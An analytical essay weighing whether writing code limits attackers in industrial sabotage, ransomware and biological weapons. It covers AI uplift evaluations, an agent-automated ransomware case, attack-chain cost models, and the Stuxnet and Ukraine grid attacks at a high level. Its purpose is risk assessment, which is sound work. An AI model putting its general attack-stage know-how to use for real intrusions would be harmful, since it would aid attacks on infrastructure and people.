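# Is writing code the bottleneck in sophisticated attacks? Industrial sabotage, ransomware and biological weapons compared

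## What the question means and the background it needs

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack, by what stages, with what chance of success and what harm. Security teams write threat models for computer networks and power grids; biosecurity analysts write them for deliberate outbreaks of disease. In recent years both groups have had to decide what to do about large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code on request. A common line of reasoning is that attackers used to lack the expertise to write what an attack requires, and that a model which does the writing removes the obstacle. Set out as an argument, it runs:

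1. Sophisticated attacks need expert code or expert text.
2. Language models supply both, to people who could not produce either.
3. So language models will make sophisticated attacks more common.

Industrial sabotage, ransomware (in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment) and biological weapons are a good test of this argument because people apply it to all three and they have little else in common.

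Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. "Need" only means that an attack fails without the code or the text. Every attack also needs electricity, but nobody expects cheaper electricity to bring more attacks, because attackers already have all they want. The conclusion follows only if attackers are short of code or text. A hypothetical gang that can write tools for a hundred break-ins a month but can get into only five networks will attack five victims. With a model that writes the tools ten times as fast, it would still attack five. Its bottleneck, the stage where an improvement would noticeably change what it can do, is getting into networks.

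The second premise has held up well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February 2026, found that AI systems were particularly good at discovering software flaws and writing malicious code, though it identified no attack that AI had carried out entirely by itself. Five months later, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described the JadePuffer attack, in which a single hacker used agents (language models that can use tools to take many steps on their own) to automate most of a ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim.

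There is also a serious case that expert labour was in short supply, at least in computing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that human constraints have limited cyberattacks and that AI labour threatens to lift the limit. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind make an economic version of the argument in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, such costs have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups, and AI could make those costs collapse. If so, the missing premise holds for some attackers. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also gives a reason not to assume the argument applies to other weapons. A cyberattack needs no goods that a government can easily regulate, while a biological weapon needs a laboratory and a radiological one needs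 radioactive material.

### Code and text, and the three other limits

"Code and text" includes plans, translations and troubleshooting advice as well as programs and emails. *Hacking with AI*, a 2024 report from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, lists the outputs that could help a hacker: new text, analysis of existing text, new code, analysis of existing code, fake images and voices, and step-by-step guidance. All of these are forms of explicit knowledge, the kind that a person can write down and pass on, as in a recipe.

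Some things that look like text count as access instead. A password is a string of characters, but skill at writing does not produce a particular engineer's password. Someone has to steal it, buy it or trick her into giving it up, though an email used to trick her still counts as text. A factory's private wiring diagrams count as access for the same reason.

Access means a foothold in a network, a site, a supply channel or an organisation. Even an attacker with the right skills and tools needs it. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice or from working alongside others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, an experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, which a beginner can't learn from the recipe alone. Logistics covers the people, money, materials, premises and timing needed to carry out a plan, even when the instructions are easy to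 find.

These limits overlap in practice, and agents make them harder to separate. An agent that tries a stolen password on several servers is doing more than writing code, and if the password works on one of them, the agent has gained access. So it makes sense to ask which stage of an attack an agent completed, whatever form its output took.

The help an attacker gets from an AI model is usually called uplift, meaning the improvement over what they could do with other available tools. If a search engine would have found the same instructions in the same time, the uplift is nil, however alarming the instructions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and partly because safety researchers use it with risk in mind while researchers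 on human performance use it for any measurable gain. Threat models also need Rodriguez and colleagues' distinction between capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. A criminal who is already skilled may get a great deal of throughput uplift but no capability uplift.

Developers have built the idea into company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model crosses if it gives expert-level interactive instruction that provides "material uplift" and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Instruction can have that result only if access, tacit knowledge and logistics are either unimportant or covered by the instruction. The evaluation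 makes a narrower criticism, that the developer does not specify how much uplift counts as material.

### Stages of an attack, in networks and in laboratories

The standard picture of a computer intrusion comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin that draws on intrusions the company observed between 2004 and 2010. It divides an attack into seven stages. In reconnaissance, the intruders research and choose a target. In weaponisation, they combine malicious software with a means of triggering it, often inside an ordinary-looking document. Delivery gets the package to the target, for instance by email. In exploitation, the intruders' code runs, either because of a flaw in a program or because a person opened something. Installation gives them a lasting presence, and command and control gives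 them a channel for directing it from outside. In the final stage, actions on objectives, they steal data, destroy it or move on to other machines. The paper calls this sequence a chain because a failure at any stage interrupts the whole attack. Expert code matters most around weaponisation and exploitation. At the command and control stage, according to the paper, advanced intrusions relied on a human operator with "hands on the keyboard", and AI agents have begun to take over this kind of work.

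The chain ends at an objective inside a computer, which is enough for theft or ransomware, but sabotaging a power station also requires affecting physical equipment. Information technology (IT) handles data, while operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. OT includes industrial control systems, the computers, controllers and operator screens that run a plant, a grid or a water system. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, the main concern in IT is the confidentiality and integrity of data, and a short outage is tolerable. In OT, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the process, and even a momentary stop may be unacceptable. OT components last ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for IT components. OT often runs on proprietary systems and protocols, and its networks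 sometimes require the expertise of control engineers.

Old equipment that nobody dares to restart can be easy to break into, but the other differences between IT and OT do not favour an attacker. An intruder who can read the payroll on a company's office network may still have no way to reach a pump, and one who can reach the pump may not know what happens to the process when it stops. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI changes risks to critical infrastructure, accepts that language models lower the expertise needed at several stages of an attack, but adds that attackers still need access to the target and operational judgement. It also says that IT techniques work in OT only with knowledge of the protocols, the physical process and the engineering of the particular site. A model can supply the part of that knowledge that is in textbooks, but some of it is recorded only in the plant's own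 files or known only to its operators.

A biological weapons programme also has stages, but what passes from one to the next is living or biologically active material, which can't be copied perfectly and for free as software can. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* lists the stages as agent selection, production, scale-up, stabilisation, testing, dissemination and weaponisation. Each calls for different expertise and exposes the material to contamination or to changes in its surroundings that can ruin it. The programme also has no network to break into and must build, staff and hide its own premises, so tacit knowledge and logistics matter at every stage, whereas in an intrusion they might matter at one or two. She argues that even a perfect agent design is an early step towards a weapon.

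### Where the assumption comes from, and who disputes it

Part of the answer is how models have been tested. Early safety tests gave language models puzzles and questions. In cyber, the most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters in a small, artificial system. Rodriguez and colleagues ran fifty of these challenges on a Gemini model that has long been superseded, and it solved eleven. Such a test is easy to score because the string either appears in the output or does not. Rodriguez and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests are also easy to measure and to run in quantity. Gaining a supplier's trust can't be scored that way, so the tests gave a lot of evidence about code and answers but very little about the rest of an attack. Most cyber evaluations still tested isolated skills when the *International AI Safety Report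 2026* came out.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that many papers treat success at a task as direct evidence of risk, when risk also depends on how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm would follow. Their best example is phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could write fluent emails for anyone, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The non-profit Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. The numbers then stayed roughly level.

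Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. The inference is reasonable, though the data are thin. They allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools. The figures stop in 2024, and a count of attacks does not show whether each one worked better. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's suggestion that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of whether a model can write convincing emails measures a skill that some scammers do not want.

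Others who doubt the assumption point to access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on export controls for AI, holds that AI scales up the exploitation of existing gaps but does not yet create access where an organisation's basic security is sound. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports estimates of how much AI would help at each step of an attack. The estimators agreed that segmentation, the division of a network into separate compartments, is a barrier to spreading between machines that AI cannot overcome at any level of capability, but this is a judgement and nobody has measured it. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, doubts the forecasts of catastrophe for a different reason, which is that AI excels at detection but struggles with deception, so it should help defenders more.

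In biology, the assumption is older than language models. Ouagrham-Gormley traces it to the 1980s. Analysts have since said that one technology after another, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people. She thinks they overrate explicit knowledge, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that finds the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated.

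Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) raises a worry that survives some of these objections. People used to spend years in a profession acquiring a dangerous skill, and in those years they also learned restraint. AI can give people the ability without the skill, and so without the professional norms. On this view, the important change is in who can attack, even if the total barely changes. The argument is strongest where a model alone provides the ability, as is increasingly the case in hacking. For weapons, it rests on the assumption that advice is most of what an outsider lacks.

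### An early attempt to split the question

DFRLab made one of the first attempts to replace the question "can AI help hackers?" with narrower ones that could be answered. Its report grouped the steps of an intrusion into five phases: reconnaissance, gaining access, moving deeper into the system, causing the impact, and evading defences. For each phase, it asked whether AI made skilled attackers better and, separately, whether it enabled new people to carry out attacks. The answers differed by phase. Skilled attackers and newcomers both stood to gain in social engineering, the manipulation of people, and those with few resources stood to gain most from faster gathering of public information. For finding new software flaws, the models available at the time did not outperform existing tools.

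The report also included a week-long experiment in which four people, three of whom had never written code, played online hacking games with either Google Search or ChatGPT. ChatGPT supplied single commands quickly, but it also made errors that a novice could not catch. When asked to reverse a thirty-character string, it got twenty-five characters right, including the beginning and the end. One participant followed an incorrect value for more than an hour.

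The paper's answers are now out of date, though its way of dividing the question has held up much better. Four people are too few to support any general finding, and the model was GPT-3.5 as of June 2023. The paper warned that more accurate code or real autonomy would change its conclusions, and both have since arrived.

### What the record leaves out

Any such comparison relies on published cases, which are a skewed sample. Successful attacks leave victims, and attacks that defenders or police expose leave reports, but people who give up at the planning stage usually leave no record. Hutchins and colleagues observe that even when defenders notice an attack, most detections reveal only a few details of a single phase. They urge defenders to study failed intrusions as closely as successful ones.

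The absence of failed attackers from the record biases the argument in both directions. Successful intrusions were carried out by people who could write the code or buy it, so a history of them leaves out would-be attackers who could do neither and makes coding look easier to overcome. It also leaves out people who never found a way in, which makes gaining access look easier. Biology is a partial exception, because historians have studied programmes that struggled or failed, such as those of Iraq and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. However, there are few such programmes, and all of them predate language models.

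Evidence on AI itself is even patchier. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that reports of AI-related incidents are too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and that old incidents may be a poor guide to new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in attacks could reflect better detection as easily as AI, and that data on what states do with AI in biology and chemistry are often classified. Much of the public evidence comes from developers who monitor their own services for misuse. Their reports don't cover attackers who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on private computers.

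## How to tell which stage of an attack is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is a stage whose improvement would noticeably raise an attacker's speed, success rate or number of attacks. Analysts cannot observe this effect directly, because the attack with the improved stage did not happen. They instead estimate the stage's share of the cost and elapsed time, how likely attackers are to fail at it, and whether attackers can buy it from someone else. These measures can pick out different stages of the same attack.

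Suppose a group spends forty weeks on sabotaging a factory, with the following invented figures.

| Stage | Weeks | Share of cost | Chance of success | For sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 4 | 10% | 0.9 | Partly |
| Writing tools | 6 | 45% | 0.9 | Yes |
| Gaining access | 10 | 15% | 0.05 | Sometimes |
| Learning the target | 12 | 20% | 0.9 | No |
| Execution | 8 | 10% | 0.9 | No |

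Which stage is the bottleneck depends on whether you measure cost, time or the chance of failure. Writing tools costs the most, learning how the factory runs and what would damage it takes the longest, and gaining access is the most likely to fail, which it does nineteen times out of twenty. Good programmers are expensive, but a group that can afford several of them may have its tools in six weeks. Learning the target is cheap but slow, because it might take one patient person three months of reading manuals and watching network traffic.

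Whether attackers can buy a stage changes how to read the other columns. A group without programmers can buy tools instead of writing them if someone sells suitable ones. Even the stage with the worst odds is sometimes for sale, because criminals called initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others, though a buyer who wants to get into one particular factory may find nobody selling access to it. A language model that writes tools therefore gives little uplift to a group that could already buy what it needed, but a lot to a group with no money or no seller it trusts.

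### How much time a faster stage saves

Let p be the share of the attack's time that a model affects, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. If the whole attack used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p, and the affected part now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

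Now suppose a model writes the factory group's tools instantly. Tool writing takes 6 of the 40 weeks, so p is 0.15 and p/s falls to zero. The attack then takes 34 weeks, and the speed-up is 40/34, or 1.18 times. Suppose instead that a model is worse at code but makes reconnaissance, tool writing and learning the target each four times as fast. Those stages drop from 22 weeks to 5.5. The other 18 weeks don't change, so the total is 23.5 weeks and the speed-up is 40/23.5, or 1.70 times. This group therefore gains much more from moderate help with three stages than from perfect help with one. Even if all three stages took no time, gaining access and execution would still take 18 weeks, so the attack could become at most about 2.2 times as fast.

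The rule assumes that the stages happen one after another. If the programmers work while their colleagues are still trying to gain access to the target, and finish first, then faster programming would not make the attack happen sooner.

It also measures how quickly the group completes one attack, not how many it completes in a given time. If a separate specialist handles each stage and starts on the next factory as soon as they finish with the last, the group completes an attack every twelve weeks, because the slowest stage, learning the target, takes that long. Writing the tools instantly would not change that. Making the three stages four times faster would leave gaining access as the slowest stage, at ten weeks. The group would then carry out 1.2 times as many attacks, although each would take much less time from start to finish.

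### How much a more reliable stage helps

If an attack needs every stage to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The factory group has a 0.9 chance at each of four stages and a 0.05 chance of gaining access, so its overall chance is 3.3%. Perfecting one of the four stages raises that to 3.6%, and perfecting all four raises it to 5%. Improving access alone, from 0.05 to 0.10, raises it to 6.6%. A model that wrote flawless tools would therefore help this group less than a slightly better way of getting in.

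*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the same product, but defines each probability as the chance of passing a stage given success at the ones before it. This matters because stages are rarely independent. Suppose half of all factories are careless and half are careful, and an attack has two stages, each of which succeeds 90% of the time at a careless factory and 10% of the time at a careful one. An analyst who measures the stages separately will find an average success rate of 0.5 for each and multiply them to get 0.25. The true figure is 0.41, because attackers who pass the first stage are mostly at careless factories, where the second is also easy.

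How well attackers carry out one stage can also affect their chance of success in later ones. Attackers who know more about a company's staff can send them more convincing fraudulent emails, so help with reconnaissance may show up as a higher chance of gaining access. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* handles this by sometimes treating reconnaissance as certain to succeed and counting its quality in the later stages.

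Retries have a larger effect. An attacker who makes n independent tries, each with probability q of success, gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.05, twenty tries give a 64% chance of getting through, and the factory attack as a whole then succeeds 42% of the time. Doubling q to 0.10 would raise the 64% only to 88%. Retries are probably the best reason to take code seriously even where access looks like the bottleneck, because if every try needs a fresh tool, a model that writes tools quickly gives the attacker more tries.

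The formula overstates the benefit of repeated attempts when they are not independent. Twenty attempts on one well-maintained server may all fail for the same reason, and in a real factory a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Failed attempts usually matter less in tests of AI models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would pass a test with 200 independent attempts about 87% of the time.

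Attackers may also have several routes through a stage. Suppose phishing has a 0.2 chance of getting them in and a software flaw has a 0.05 chance. If they can try both and the attempts are independent, the combined chance is 0.2 + 0.05 − (0.2 × 0.05), or 0.24. Doubling the chance for the software flaw raises the total only to 0.28. If they have time for just one route, they will still choose phishing, so the improvement doesn't help them.

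*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied rules of this kind to nine types of attack and found no single answer. Of the fourteen steps it considered, AI helped most with gaining initial access, running malicious code on the target's machines and causing the final damage. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the rise in risk, and none dominated. For eight of the nine types, the estimates came from a language model playing the part of security experts, and the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

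### The best evidence that code is the bottleneck

The strongest support for the assumption comes from a survey that Rodriguez and colleagues published in March 2025. They chose thirteen attacks, none earlier than 2010, that had caused or could have caused catastrophic loss of life, large economic damage or state-level espionage. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks and received a detailed description of what the original attackers did and achieved in each of the seven phases of the Lockheed Martin chain. For every phase, they estimated the days of work and the direct expenses, such as hardware, that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI tools. They gave ranges and rated their own confidence.

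Seven of the attacks had two expert reviewers, and the other six had one. When there were two reviewers, each read the other's reasoning and could revise their own figures. When there was only one, a second expert commented anonymously. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and calculated each phase's share of the total. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's resources. The counts in the results below appear to be the number of attacks in which the phase met that threshold.

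| Phase | Attacks (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Weaponisation, or preparing the malicious software, has by far the largest share of the cost. The speed-up rule works for money as well as for time. If a model made weaponisation free, an attack with these average shares would cost 64% as much, and a fixed budget would pay for 1.56 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance became free too, the budget would pay for 2.23 times as many. Few models would do a whole phase, and Google later combined cost estimates of this kind with estimates of how much of each phase AI could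 foreseeably automate. With half of weaponisation automated, the budget would pay for 1.22 times as many attacks. These are still real gains, which anyone who thinks attackers are short of code can fairly cite.

### How far to trust the survey

The 10% threshold is a loose definition of a bottleneck. If seven phases cost the same, each would account for 14.3% of the total, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The thirteen attacks have 34 bottlenecks between them, or 2.6 per attack, and weaponisation is not a bottleneck in four of the attacks.

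It is also unclear which attacks the averages cover. According to the paper, they cover the cases in which the phase was a bottleneck, but that cannot be right for exploitation, delivery, command and control, or installation, whose averages are all below 10%. The seven averages add up to about 100%, as they would if each one covered all thirteen attacks. If so, the 36% average for weaponisation is unrepresentative, because that phase took roughly half the cost in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck and less than a tenth in the other four.

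Actions on objectives is the most expensive phase in dollars, costing more than twice as much as weaponisation. This is because of one case, SolarWinds, the 2020 campaign in which spies reached many organisations through a software update. Without it, the phase's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share falls from 17.6% to 11%. Assuming again that the averages cover all thirteen attacks, actions on objectives made up nearly 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds. Excluding that attack would then raise weaponisation's share to almost 39%, so the outlier is not a reason to dismiss the result.

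A more serious problem is that weaponisation covers more than writing code. The real cases of AI misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues file under it include requests for fake company profiles and publicity campaign ideas. A language model can supply those too, so they still fit the broader claim that attackers lack code and text. But the techniques listed for the phase also include "valid accounts", meaning working logins, which are a form of access rather than code or text. The survey does not separate the resources needed for programming from those needed for the rest of the phase.

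At $500,000 a year, $206,700 is about five months of one expert's time. A government or a successful ransomware gang can afford that, so the expense alone would rarely stop them. But the survey measures what a competent person spends, and a beginner might never finish the work at any price. The survey could therefore understate how much writing code holds unskilled people back.

The assumed salary also affects each phase's share of the total cost. Suppose one phase takes a fifth of a year's work and another needs $50,000 worth of servers. At Google's salary, the work costs $100,000, or two-thirds of the total. For a group that pays a tenth as much, it costs $10,000, or a sixth. Estimates based on expensive labour therefore tend to make the labour-heavy phases look like the bottleneck.

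The experts also knew how each attack had gone, so they did not have to budget for dead ends or for discovering what the original attackers had to find out for themselves. Their estimates for reconnaissance and the work inside a network are therefore probably too low. The survey's phase-by-phase costing follows *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, 2020), which describes the method as most accurate for specific attacks and more limited when there are many possible routes. Repeating a known attack is a very specific case, whereas a real attacker who finds one route too expensive can look for another.

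Finally, eleven of the thirteen cases were attacks on ordinary IT: data breaches, espionage, and ransomware or other destructive software. Only Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid were aimed at physical equipment, and Rodriguez and colleagues give no separate figures for them. The seven-phase chain also suits attacks on physical equipment badly. An article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, criticises the chain for leaving out the intelligence that intruders collect about a system once they are inside, and their movement back and forth between steps. Collecting this intelligence is the longest stage of the invented factory attack, but the survey has no row for it.

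The paper's model scores are out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the twelve hard challenges, whereas Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had solved eleven. The cost estimates are less dated because the experts assumed an attacker without AI.

### Attackers who leave no record

The survey gives costs only for completed attacks, so it does not measure the chance of failure, which is where the factory group's access problem was most obvious. Incident records generally have this weakness, and the invented figures show how large it can be.

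Suppose 1,000 groups try the factory attack. About 100 give up at reconnaissance, and 90 more fail to produce working tools. Of the remaining 810, about 770 never get in. About eight fail later, and 33 succeed. A historian who studies only the 33 will find that they all passed five stages. She can learn what each stage cost and how long it took, but not that one stage stopped about three-quarters of the groups and no other stage stopped more than about a tenth.

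Adding failed attacks to the sample helps, but it introduces a new bias. The 770 groups that tried to get in may have left traces in the factory's logs. The 90 that could not write their tools never touched its network, so no defender knows they existed. A record of blocked intrusions will therefore include many groups that failed to get in and almost none that failed to write their tools, even if coding stops many groups. Anyone who uses incident reports to argue that attackers rarely lack code has to account for this bias.

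The sample is also biased because Rodriguez and colleagues picked attacks for their exceptional impact, which may have been due to exceptionally good tools. The page for *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Hear This Idea's podcast interview with a cyber conflict researcher at ETH Zurich, notes that past operations often look messier and less successful than press coverage suggests.

The solution is to start from a list of those who wanted to attack, whether or not they did. No such list exists for individuals, but something close to one exists for states because governments announce their military cyber commands.

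### What a state needs besides exploits

By May 2022 more than forty states had publicly set up a cyber force, according to Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*. Nakayama (2023), in *No shortcuts*, a review of Smeets's book of that name, reports Smeets's view that few states actually carry out cyber operations, and names Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and the United States among them. Some of the others may prefer restraint or be good at secrecy, so the gap between the two numbers is not a clean measure of failure. But the gap is large, and these organisations have budgets and can recruit programmers.

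Smeets explains this by listing what a cyber force needs: people, exploits (ways to take advantage of flaws in software or hardware), a toolset, infrastructure and an organisational structure. He puts people first, and only some of them are technical. Besides those who find flaws, write tools and run the operation, a force needs linguists, strategists, staff to register accounts or buy capabilities from private companies, and analysts who know the target country well enough to predict how people in the network will react. A force that answers to a legal system also needs lawyers at every stage of planning. A criminal gang doesn't, so part of the list applies only to governments.

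Smeets thinks commentators pay too much attention to zero-days, which exploit flaws that the software's maker does not know about. He cites Rob Joyce, who ran the US National Security Agency's hacking unit and said of large networks that "persistence and focus will get you in". Known flaws often work just as well, because fixes are slow. By Smeets's figures, suppliers of industrial supervisory systems took 150 days on average to produce a fix, and their customers can take a long time to install it. This weakens the idea that attackers have to wait for rare expert discoveries, at least to enter large networks. They still need code, because somebody has to write or buy the tool that exploits the known flaw.

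His account differs most from the survey's on infrastructure. Some infrastructure serves a particular operation, such as the servers and domain names attackers use to control the machines they have taken over. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for targeting people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. The rest is preparation that carries over between operations. Mature forces keep databases of possible targets and build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training people and testing tools. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has a database with details of the computers that engineers and system administrators use at network operation centres around the world. Testing is also hard, and Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer's view that knowing what a tool will encounter, and how to cope with it, is harder than finding a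 flaw to exploit.

Organisational structure is the least tangible item. As American University's review of *No Shortcuts* summarises it, a good structure brings resources and knowledge together, while a bad one blurs the line between military work and espionage and makes exposure more likely.

Smeets measures different costs from Rodriguez and colleagues, so they can both be right. The Google experts estimated the cost of one more attack by a person who already had the training. Smeets counts what a state must build before its first serious operation, and most of that never appears in the price of any single attack. Cheaper code helps a force more if it already has the rest of what it needs. Otherwise, it supplies exploits and tools that the state could often have bought.

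Smeets's inventory lists what a force needs but does not show what it is short of. He gives no breakdown of cost or time and no failure rates. He also wrote before ChatGPT, when people had to do all the work of linguists, testers and analysts. Language models can now do some of that work, so even on his account they could affect more than exploits and tools.

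## Attacks on industrial control systems, stage by stage

An attack on a power grid or a factory starts like an attack on any other company, with a fraudulent email or a stolen password that lets intruders into the office network. They then have to cross into the operational technology (OT) that runs the plant, learn how the physical process works, build and test tools for disrupting it, and cause a physical effect that lasts despite staff efforts to undo it.

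Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee published an industrial version of the Lockheed Martin chain in 2015. They applied it to a blackout in Ukraine in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written with Tim Conway for E-ISAC, through which North American electricity companies share information about threats. In the first half of their version, intruders break into the control system and gather enough information to plan an attack. In the second half, they develop, test, install and use a capability. Intruders can finish the first half without knowing how to begin the second.

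### Why sending commands is not enough

Plants use controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate machinery such as pumps and valves. Staff watch and adjust the process from screens in a control room. Intruders who gain access to one of those screens can often send valid commands straight away, but whether the commands do harm depends on the plant.

Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, take the example of attackers who want to burst a pipeline. The attackers need to know how much pressure the pipe can stand, which pumps feed that section, how to make those pumps raise the pressure, and which safety features would activate. They may be unable to disable some of these features. A mechanical relief valve, for example, has no network connection and opens at its set pressure regardless of computer commands, so attackers with complete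 control of the pumps could still cause no more than a release of gas.

Specialists call this knowledge process comprehension. It does not transfer easily from one site to another. Cary and Cebul point out that a company making the same product in two factories may run them on very different control systems. Intruders can steal documents about a site, and a language model could help them read a large number quickly. But to find out how a particular turbine behaves when several controllers stop at once, they may have to test similar equipment or the turbine itself.

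### Stuxnet

The attackers behind Stuxnet rehearsed the most. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and it damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm also travelled on removable drives. Once it reached the right controllers, it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

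Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) dates the earliest version then known to June 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That suggests roughly six months from release to effect. Symantec later found a version that was already circulating in 2007, so the preparation took much longer.

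Stuxnet's code was exceptional, and Symantec thought it might have taken five to ten core developers six months. But it depended on facts that programmers don't normally know, such as which speeds damage a centrifuge and how the machines at Natanz were arranged. According to Cary and Cebul, the attackers reportedly tested the worm on many of the machines involved in enrichment, which must have been expensive and laborious. Even if the programming were free, an attacker repeating this today would still need centrifuges to test on.

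Stuxnet "basically worked", according to The CyberWire's coverage of an assessment of three industrial attacks. But the attackers lost control of its spread. It reached around 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with Natanz, and in 2010 security researchers found and analyzed it.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the office networks by email more than six months earlier, and E-ISAC's timeline begins in March. They stole passwords, used the companies' remote connections to reach the control networks, and learned to operate three different grid management systems. Then, within half an hour, they took over operators' workstations at all three companies and opened the circuit breakers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*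 (2016), an official US alert, also describes remote attackers using legitimate credentials to operate the breakers.

Assante, Lee and Conway rejected some early accounts that blamed the blackout on malware, because neither the program that gave the attackers their foothold nor the one that wiped the companies' disks could have caused an outage. The attackers did write corrupted firmware, the built-in software of a device, for communications equipment at the substations, so that staff could not reconnect the power remotely. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls and arranged for the backup power in one company's own buildings to fail. The three analysts were highly confident that the attackers had tested their methods beforehand. They judged that the attackers' strongest capability was their ability to carry out long reconnaissance and a synchronised attack on several sites,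 rather than their tools or expertise. The companies switched to manual operation and restored the power within hours.

The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, when a program known as Crashoverride opened the breakers at a transmission station north of Kyiv. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, reconstructed the intrusion from logs and recovered files. The attackers were in the office network by October at the latest, and possibly from January. They reached the control network on 1 December, became much more active on 12 December, and installed the malware a few days later. He found that they moved around with stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools, using methods a junior security tester would recognise. He concluded that they had not needed the custom backdoor that earlier analyses had drawn attention to.

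The final payload was unusual in having separate modules for different kinds of grid equipment and a timer to set them off. According to Cary and Cebul, two modules relied on information from the 2015 attack, while two others searched the network for equipment that the attackers had not identified. The attackers therefore used code to make up for some of what they had not learned. This lends some support to the assumption that better code makes attacks easier, even at the stage where knowledge of the plant matters most.

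The 2016 attack used more elaborate malware than the 2015 attack but, on the public figures, caused less disruption. The 2015 outage lasted about three hours at one company, and SecurityWeek gives a maximum of six hours. In 2016, operators restored power after an hour, according to Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*. No good count exists of the customers affected in 2016. The BBC reported at the time that Kyiv lost about a fifth of the power it was using that night, which cannot be compared directly with the 225,000 customers affected in 2015.

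These two cases show that attackers can cause a blackout without purpose-built industrial malware, and that having it does not guarantee a longer one. They differ too much to show that people at consoles are generally more effective than malware. The 2015 attackers hit three local distribution companies, while the 2016 attackers hit one transmission station, and by then the defenders had had a year to learn from the first attack.

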